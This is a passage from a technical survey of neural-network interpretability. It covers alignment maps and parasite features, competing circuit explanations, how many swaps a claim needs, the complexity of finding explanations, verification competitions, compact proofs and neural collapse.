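The language models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. They had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm first records which name is repeated and then outputs the other one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could align them with the algorithm. These maps also achieved perfect alignment for models of every size when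 the weights were random.

Testing on new names reduced the problem. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the score was low, so the map had depended on the particular names. In the digit example, a researcher could train the map on some people's handwriting and test it on other people's. But a high score on new handwriting would be weaker evidence than it seems, because in the other experiments the maps worked on new inputs even when the network could not do the task.

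### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in activation space. Activations along one, the discriminative direction, reveal some property of the input. Moving the activations along the other, the steering direction, changes the output. A parasite feature converts the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction into a shift along the steering direction, although the network never connects the two.

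An invented road sign classifier has two units in one layer. Unit $p$ outputs 1 for photographs taken at night and −1 for those taken by day, but has no connections to later layers. The classifier answers "stop" if unit $q$ is positive and "yield" if it is negative. All the test photographs show yield signs and give $q = -0.5$. A clearly wrong candidate algorithm answers "stop" at night and "yield" by day.

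Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ one of the coordinates. The activations $(p, q)$ are (−1, −0.5) for a daytime base and (1, −0.5) for a night-time source. Replacing the base's value of this coordinate with the source's adds 1 to both of the base's activations, which gives (0, 0.5). Since $q$ is now positive, the network outputs "stop", as the absurd algorithm predicts. The time of day has changed the output through $p$, a unit that the network does not use.

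An ordinary test would reveal the mistake here, because the network still classifies an unaltered night-time photograph of a yield sign as "yield". Parasites are more dangerous when the candidate algorithm predicts the ordinary outputs correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever a layer has both directions and its activations lie far enough from the point where the output changes, compared with how much they vary within each group of inputs. The two directions may even be at right angles. Under stricter assumptions, a similar theorem covers rotations, the more restricted maps that distributed alignment search normally uses.

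In experiments, they found parasites in two language models. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they trained a map that let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The map was a rotation followed by a linear function of only two coordinates, and it had a much stronger effect than a rotation alone.

The other case was an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one to the tens. If that variable is given its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91. Llama 3.1, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Rotations could not align the model with the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

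Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the model used what the map had found. They moved the activations to many points in the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten only along the other diagonal. In the same test of a genuine rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs. Removing the two coordinates from the addition model lowered its accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and accuracy was about the same after removing random pairs of coordinates. The two coordinates therefore contributed little to accuracy, although other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss. The model may still compute a carry in another form that these maps do not detect.

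### Counting the explanations of small networks

Even without a flexible map, a network may have several explanations that pass the same tests. Identifiability means that the evidence singles out one explanation rather than several incompatible ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for it by training networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In their study, two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

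Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes the exclusive or of two bits. They started by looking for circuits, running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation is consistent if translating the activations of earlier units into bits and applying the gate gives the same result as translating the unit's own activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

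A circuit can have more than one valid interpretation. Suppose a circuit computes the exclusive or of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Two of its units both output $x_1 + x_2$, and later units use only their average. The sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a unit is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". Exclusive or means "OR but not AND", so we can label either unit OR and the other AND, and explain the output equally well.

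Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and used interchange interventions to locate them. They tested only two algorithms on the same network, and both achieved a perfect score. Together the two had 159 perfect mappings, not counting redundant ones. Interchange interventions therefore ruled out many explanations but did not determine which algorithm the network ran or where.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Recognising a thousand classes may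 constrain the explanations more than computing one gate does, but nobody can list all the explanations of such a classifier to check.

In one experiment on images, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart. They examined its last few layers, which had only ten units in total, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole classifier, so the classifier has at least 3,209 as well.

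These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Many circuits may differ only by an unnecessary connection, and requiring circuits to be minimal would exclude some of them. But minimal explanations need not be unique, just as there can be more than one minimal set of pixels sufficient for a classification.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again. The researchers made separate sets of sequences from rare and common words, plus a mixed set, and searched for a circuit three times per set in every model, which gave 75 circuits.

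Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models had several redundant paths and that the search kept different ones each time. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, which would normally suggest that the models process rare words differently. But connections found only with rare words also improved the results on common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the sets were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between rare and common words also worked.

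The tests' ability to detect a real difference was checked on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models examined, the tests correctly showed that the two rules used different parts of the model. This makes the negative result for rare words somewhat more credible, but that result covers only connections between whole components, so a model could still treat rare words differently inside a component.

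They also found that a common shortcut in testing circuits hides such differences. The shortcut keeps every connection that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, which can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Żukowska and colleagues found different circuits for one class and also attributed the differences to redundancy. Running each circuit on the photographs used to find the others would test that explanation for an image classifier.

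### How many swaps a claim needs

Even when only one explanation is correct, researchers have to establish it from a limited number of swaps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many they need. Let $D^*$ be the information that one trial gives, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If the chance of accepting a false claim must not exceed $\alpha$, the expected number of trials is at least

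$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. In the digit example, $D^*$ is zero for anyone who tries to tell $v$ from $w$ by looking only at the network's answers, because both algorithms always give the same answers.

For a claim about one set of units, $D^*$ depends on the gap between the true success rate and the claimed rate. Suppose we claim that swaps succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. If the true rate is 95 per cent, $D^*$ is about 0.0167, and establishing the claim takes at least 179 swaps on average. If the true rate is 91 per cent, it takes at least about 5,200. As the true rate approaches the claimed rate, the number of swaps needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

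He and colleagues tested this law on recurrent toy networks and language models. The toy networks read a sequence of bits and tracked whether the number of ones was odd, much as in the digit example. All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate, but they differed in the size of the smallest set of units whose swaps succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Networks with the same behaviour can therefore differ in more than the choices a search program makes.

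One study tested claims that a task needed no more than a given number of attention heads, using seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. It registered each claim beforehand, along with the number of swaps it expected certification to take. Of 223 claims, 220 were certified, after between 32 and about 45,000 swaps, and the number of swaps fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them. The usual practice of estimating a success rate from a fixed batch was much less reliable. With 100 prompts, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time.

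Showing that a small circuit works takes only one example, but showing that no smaller one works takes much more computation because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps. A certificate guarantees only how often the swaps succeed, so a parasite feature with a high success rate could also receive one.

### What each remedy gives up

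If researchers restrict the alignment map, most simply to linear functions, the theorem about arbitrary maps no longer applies. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for using linear maps in the largest Pythia model they tested. As the model learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored nearly perfectly from the start. The researchers found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps miss any feature that a network stores non-linearly, and parasites show that they still allow some false explanations. Testing on new kinds of input and removing the supposed feature from the network are therefore useful whichever map a researcher chooses.

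Preferring simpler explanations narrows the choice further. In each of five language models that differed only in their random starting weights, He and colleagues found that exactly one pair of attention heads passed at a threshold of 90 per cent and no single head did, so the smallest passing circuit was unique. But at 95 per cent, some of these models needed three heads, so the answer depends on the threshold the researcher picks. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Training does not necessarily produce the simplest computation, so choosing the simplest explanation can mean rejecting the correct one.

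Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. These criteria would exclude many of the rival explanations they found, but explanations would be longer and take more work to check.

The remaining option is to accept a class of equivalent explanations. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different quantities but make the same predictions. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which describes what the members of the class share. Accepting a class means no longer claiming to have found the one mechanism, and explanations that agree on every swap tried so far may disagree on the next. An engineer could use any of them to predict when a classifier will answer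 "truck". To stop the classifier from relying on the road beneath the truck, the engineer would need to know which units to change, and might have to change several redundant paths at once.

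## The computational cost of finding and proving explanations

Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation of a network only because their networks had very few units. For larger networks, researchers need a search that skips most candidate explanations. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows when a fast search is unlikely to exist.

### Three questions about one decision

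A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Running a classifier on one image is in P. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can changing at most ten pixels alter the predicted class?" is in NP, because an altered image that the classifier labels differently is evidence for "yes". A question is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. "Is this pixel set sufficient?" is in coNP, because an image with the same values at those pixels but a different predicted class is evidence for "no".

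The level above both, written $\Sigma_2^p$, includes questions such as "Is there a sufficient set of at most ten pixels?" Someone who proposes a set must still show that no values of the other pixels change the classifier's output. A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves the complete problems of any of these three classes, and that those of $\Sigma_2^p$ are the hardest, but nobody has proved either claim.

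Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that all three example questions are complete for their complexity classes when the classifier is a multilayer ReLU network with binary inputs. They compared these networks with linear classifiers and with decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
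|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs alter the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ inputs? | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

ReLU networks are hard to explain because they can encode logic puzzles. The condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" fails only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 and $x_3$ is 1. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network with one such unit per condition can output "yes" when all the units output 0 and "no" otherwise. If an image breaks one condition, the network outputs "no", and the empty set of pixels is sufficient for this "no" exactly when no image meets all the conditions. A fast way of checking sufficient sets would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, SAT, quickly. SAT is the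 problem of deciding whether any assignment meets a list of such conditions, and it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

This network has only one hidden layer, so keeping a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that even two linear classifiers are hard to explain when their votes are combined. If one outputs "yes" when a weighted sum is at least 1,000 and the other when the same sum is at most 1,000, both output "yes" only when the sum is exactly 1,000. Finding inputs that give an exact total is another NP-complete problem.

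Some architectures make explanation easier. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied additive networks, which score each input separately. If each input has only a few possible values, checking a sufficient set, finding a smallest one and finding a smallest change all take polynomial time. With continuous inputs these problems become hard, because it is then hard to find even the highest and lowest scores that a single input can produce.

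Requiring an explanation to make the classifier's answer only probable, rather than certain, does not make exact checking easy either. Barceló and colleagues showed that counting the settings of the free inputs that give a particular answer is hard even for a linear classifier. Sampling can estimate the proportion of such settings, but the guarantee is then statistical rather than exact.

### Which circuit searches are hard

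Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked the same kind of question about circuits in fully connected ReLU networks. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's answer with all other units removed. Testing a given circuit on one image takes a single run, so the hard part is choosing which units to test.

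| Task | For given images | For all possible images |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ units | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $k$ units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most $k$ units whose patching produces a chosen answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any $k$ units of a group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
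| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | Open |
| Find units that respond strongly to one set of images and weakly to another | P | Open |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP-hard" has the corresponding meaning.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units, or by a percentage that can be made as small as the user likes. This is also true of randomised methods that are allowed occasional errors. The same results hold for finding the smallest set of units to remove or patch.

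A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if the computation it requires grows steeply only with some chosen quantity, which ideally stays small in practice. For example, trying every set of five units in a network of 10,000 takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$ tests. If the number of steps grew as $2^k \times n$ instead, for circuits of $k$ units in a network of $n$, the search would take 320,000 steps. Finding a small sufficient circuit is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small at once. Checking a group of units for redundancy is fixed-parameter tractable, with the size of the group as the parameter. For a group of 20 units on a single image, testing every possible removal takes about a million runs of the network.

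The easy tasks are also useful. A quasi-minimal circuit has one unit that is known to be essential, and Hadad and colleagues obtained this guarantee with a binary search. Adolfi and colleagues argue that programs that remove one component at a time are well suited to finding such circuits, and that this explains why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the search settings. It is still unknown whether polynomial time is enough to find a circuit from which no group of units can be removed, if the circuit can be any size.

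### Proving that an input is unnecessary

An engineer may want to know whether an input affects any of a classifier's decisions, not just one particular decision. In the earlier four-pixel classifier, which answers "yes" when $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ is at least 2, $x_3$ was irrelevant to the decision on the image (1, 1, 0, 0). But when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$, the total is $1 + x_3$, so $x_3$ decides the answer. The engineer can safely discard an input only after ruling out every such case.

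The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking a single input deletion of this kind is coNP-complete for systems described by compact logic circuits, even if they choose between only two actions. Keeping an input needs no proof. A system can therefore be unnecessarily complex without anyone having a practical way to show it. The theorem is about removing inputs, so it does not directly establish how hard it is to simplify a network's internal computation.

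Simas also examined a digit classifier whose input is 16 image blocks with four possible values each. Eleven of the blocks were enough to determine every answer on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary over all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could compare its branches instead of checking each input.

### What hardness implies for trained networks

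These theorems concern the worst case. If the standard assumptions hold, no fast method works on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. Adolfi and colleagues consider worst-case analysis appropriate because researchers know little about the structure of trained networks. They accept that training might produce networks that are easier to analyse, but think the mixed results of existing circuit searches are evidence against this. That evidence is weak, since a search can also fail because it is badly designed.

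Verification gives a more direct test, because a solver either settles a query or runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or about 94 per cent. That rate is high for a type of problem that is hard in the worst case, but nearly a third of the queries concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

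The competition also shows that difficulty depends on how a network computes its answers as well as on what the answers are. The solver doesn't need to split into cases for a ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region being checked. One set of queries came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that fewer ReLUs are stable in this way. The new network computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Training can make a network easier to verify, since some methods penalise it for being hard to verify.

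SAT solvers succeed on many large problems even though SAT is hard in the worst case. Finding a small circuit that is sufficient on given images is NP-complete, so a program can efficiently translate it into a SAT problem, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers in this way. Finding a small circuit that is sufficient on all possible images is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, so an efficient translation into SAT is not expected to exist. This may help explain why a circuit can look faithful on a test set but fail on other images.

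### How large a classifier verifiers can handle

In 2025 the competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. Some of the image classifiers are older. The two residual network benchmarks below, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, come from the 2022 competition.

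| Classifiers | Parameters | Numbers per image | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average |

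The 18 queries about VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and they differ enormously in difficulty. Its presence among the benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can handle any query about a network of that size. Parameter counts can also mislead when a network has few inputs. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the solver has a much smaller space to search.

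The allowed changes are small. A benchmark based on camera movement allows shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by 1/255, a single brightness level. The designers also kept these transformers to two or three layers, and the models classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

A newer benchmark measures how verification scales on classifiers trained to be provably stable. It runs α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the class.

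| Network and allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Queries that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider network | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

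With changes of 2/255, the wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, and the verifier runs out of time on more than twice as many images. Some of these unresolved images may be stable, so certified accuracy can understate the benefit of a better network when verification is slow. With changes of 8/255, the verifier rarely runs out of time on either network, but both have less than three quarters of the accuracy of the networks trained for smaller changes.

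Ordinary classifiers are much larger than most of these networks. AlexNet had 61 million parameters in 2012, and the classifiers in the human study of single units had between 6.8 and 89 million. They also weren't trained to make proofs easier.

Finding an explanation takes more computation than checking stability, because finding a sufficient pixel set requires a query for almost every pixel. The TinyImageNet residual network takes images of 56 by 56 pixels, so one explanation could require up to 3,136 queries, or about 87 hours if each ran to the 100-second limit. For VGG-16, with 50,176 pixels and 20 minutes per query, the total would be nearly two years. In practice, many queries finish early.

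Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 programs as having returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner did so once. Rounding causes some disagreements, because verifiers often treat the network's numbers as exact while the network runs on rounded ones. The organisers' long-term goal is for each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks would become more important if verifiers became easier to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it came second, settling 3,108 queries.

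### Compact proofs

So far the computation needed for a proof has been an obstacle to explaining a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses it to measure how well someone understands the network. The paper proves that a model's accuracy over all its inputs is at least some number $b$. Anyone can prove this by running the model on every input, without understanding how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to skip most of those runs, so a shorter proof with a similar $b$ is evidence of understanding. The length of the proof and the value of $b$ both matter, because a very short proof can show that accuracy is at least zero, which is true of every model.

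They tested the idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. By inspecting the weights, they found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. For the list 5, 9, 7, 8, about 72 per cent of the attention goes to the 9, so 9 gets the highest score.

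There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, a shorter proof can assume the worst order instead of trying each one. It then checks only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, at most $64^3$, or 262,144, in total. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and bound the error. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

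| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Avoid checking every combination of three | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Also simplify the attention and the direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last column measures how much of the model's behaviour the proof treats as arbitrary. A proof that runs the model on every list treats each of the 64 scores for each of the $64^4$ lists as a separate fact, giving $2^{30}$ facts. Using the explanation cuts this to $2^{14}$ and makes the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the guarantee by under five percentage points. The next reduction is only a factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

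The bound also depends on the researcher's skill with inequalities. Without one algebraic step for bounding sums, the third proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent, although its length and the number of unexplained dimensions stay about the same. A weak bound can therefore result from clumsy mathematics as well as a poor explanation.

Gross and colleagues identify a deeper problem they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out small parts of the network that look like noise. In a patching experiment, researchers might replace those parts with zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the values that do the most damage. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.7, and ten of these parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.1 at random. The network is right about 99 per cent of the time, because the shifts mostly cancel. But they could all lower the lead, by 1 in total, so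 a proof based only on their sizes cannot guarantee that any answer is correct.

This happened even in the one-layer transformers. The main part of the matrix that sets attention was about 620 times stronger than the next largest part, so a simple approximation described it well. Bounding the remainder by its overall strength alone gave a guaranteed accuracy of 28.4 per cent, while a more careful bound gave 67.5 per cent. The same shortcut on the direct path from input to output reduced the guarantee to almost zero. Such errors can build up in many more places in a deep image classifier.

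Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more transformers that read lists of other lengths, but none of their models processed images. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a later paper on criteria for judging explanations of networks, discusses compact proofs and follow-up work.

Applying the method to photographs would require choosing the inputs over which to prove accuracy. This is easy for lists of numbers but hard for photographs because of the specification problem, the lack of an exact definition of "dog". A fixed test set would avoid this problem, but proving accuracy on one requires no understanding of the classifier. Running the classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images is an exact proof and takes little compute. A more useful target would be certified accuracy, which covers every small change to each test image. There are too many such changes to try one by one, so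 knowing how the classifier works could shorten the proof.

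## Mathematical theories of how classifiers separate classes

A proof about a trained network must allow for every small part the explanation leaves out, because those parts could all push the output in the same direction. Averages over many units or images are easier to predict, since small irregularities mostly cancel. Some researchers therefore look for general laws about classifiers, such as where the activations for each class end up, without explaining what any single unit does.

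### Neural collapse

One such law concerns the last activations before the logits. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers labelled practically every training image correctly. Training can continue at that point because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class approaches 1. During this extra training, the last activations settled into a simple pattern, which the researchers called neural collapse.

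Write $\mu_c$ for the average activation vector of the training images in class $c$, and $m_c$ for what remains after subtracting the average over all classes. Neural collapse has four properties:

1. The activations of all training images in a class converge on the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. The vectors $m_c$ become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest possible.
3. The weights that the final layer uses for the logit of class $c$ become proportional to $m_c$.
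4. The network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, $C$. The vectors $m_c$ add up to zero, so if each has length 1 and each pair has the same cosine $q$, then

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_c m_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\,q, \qquad q = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, as with the cat, car and petal directions in the example of superposition. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the angle is just over 90 degrees. No arrangement of vectors of equal length can have a lower average cosine, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative.

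Equal lengths also explain the nearest-mean rule, because when the class means are equally long, the one with the highest dot product is always the nearest. Suppose the cat, car and petal directions are the class means, and an image produces the activations (0.2, 0.7). The dot products with the three means are 0.71, −0.51 and −0.20, and the squared distances are 0.12, 2.54 and 1.93, so "cat" has both the highest dot product and the smallest distance. A theory only has to explain the first two properties, because Papyan and colleagues prove that these imply the other two if the final layer is the best one for the given activations, under either of two standard definitions of "best".

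A classifier can label its training images correctly without any of this. For example, it could keep black cats and white cats well apart in its last layer and still label both "cat". Yet the measurements moved towards the same pattern on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and in three network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). The researchers trained 480 networks, most of them to find the best learning rate for each combination of dataset and design.

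They also reported that the extra training improved accuracy on test images. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21. But on ImageNet, accuracy fell by about one point for the ResNet and 2.7 points for the DenseNet. The comparison is also biased towards showing a gain, because the researchers chose each learning rate by its test accuracy at the end of training.

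### Why training might lead to collapse

Most proofs of neural collapse use a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It treats the last activations as numbers that training can set freely, as if the earlier layers could turn any image into any vector. Training then minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights and activations.

Under these assumptions, all images in a class must have the same activations at the optimum, which is the first property. Suppose two images of one class have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving both to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) cannot raise their average loss, because the cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. It also halves the penalty, since the squared length of each vector drops from 1 to 0.5, so the original activations were not optimal.

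This argument uses no information about what the images show, so it would apply equally to a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learns nothing that carries over to new images. The proof therefore cannot explain why a classifier recognises objects in new images, though it may explain why training images collapse.

Critics also objected that activations in a real network can't be chosen freely, since they depend on the images and on the weights of earlier layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, partly answer this by proving that in very deep residual networks and transformers, the weights with the lowest penalised loss produce approximate collapse, and that the approximation improves with depth. In their experiments on image datasets, deeper networks also collapsed more.

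A rough calculation shows why depth helps. Suppose a residual network has to move an image's activations by a distance of 1 in $L$ equal steps. If each block has one layer of weights, a step of $1/L$ needs weights of about $1/L$. The sum of their squares is $L \times (1/L)^2 = 1/L$, which approaches zero as $L$ grows, so a deep enough network can place activations almost anywhere while keeping this sum small. If each block has two layers of weights, the step is the product of two weights, each about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the squares add up to about 2 at any depth. The corresponding theorem for two-layer blocks therefore requires the penalty itself to shrink.

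The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not show that gradient descent finds them. This matters because the same group had already found a case where collapse occurs even though it is not optimal. Researchers had observed collapse in earlier layers as well as the last one. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, extended the unconstrained features model to several layers and proved that this deep collapse is no longer optimal beyond two layers or two classes.

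A penalty on every layer favours arrangements with few dimensions. Ten equally separated class means need nine dimensions, and each one adds to the penalty on every layer. Ten means spaced around a circle need only two dimensions, although neighbouring classes are then closer together. With enough layers, the reduction in the total penalty outweighs the loss of separation.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to the cross-entropy loss. They argue that gradient descent still often ends in deep collapse because the loss landscape contains more solutions of this kind than of other kinds. If they are right, knowing which solutions are optimal is not enough to predict which one training will reach.

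### Collapse and unseen images

The original paper suggested that collapse helps a classifier generalise (perform well on new images). Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that almost all the evidence for collapse came from training images. They measured the variation within classes, relative to the distance between class means, on five datasets and in three families of networks. This ratio usually became very small on training images but never did on test images.

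Collapse on new images can hardly hold for training sets of every size, because a network trained on ten photographs would then have to send every future photograph to the correct class mean. When Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, variation fell on test images but rose on training images. The network that collapsed most on its training images therefore did not generalise best.

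Collapse can also discard information that a later task needs. Hui and colleagues trained a network to sort eight CIFAR-10 classes into "objects" and "animals", saving copies during training. They then retrained each copy to distinguish all eight classes, and the more collapsed copies did worse. This makes sense, since a network that maps every animal to one point no longer separates cats from frogs. However, the more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the two-class task, so the experiment does not isolate collapse as the cause.

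As a more direct test, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* by adding a term to the loss that kept the activations of a class from clustering. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified unseen images about as accurately as an ordinary one. They also trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks in which a network memorises its examples long before it can solve new ones. The clusters began to tighten during memorisation, before accuracy on new examples rose.

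Han and colleagues found that generalisation was more closely linked to flatness than to collapse. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Flatness appeared just as the networks began to generalise, and pushing them away from flat solutions delayed generalisation. Han and colleagues also proved that collapse leads to flatness under certain assumptions, which could explain why collapse and good accuracy so often appear together.

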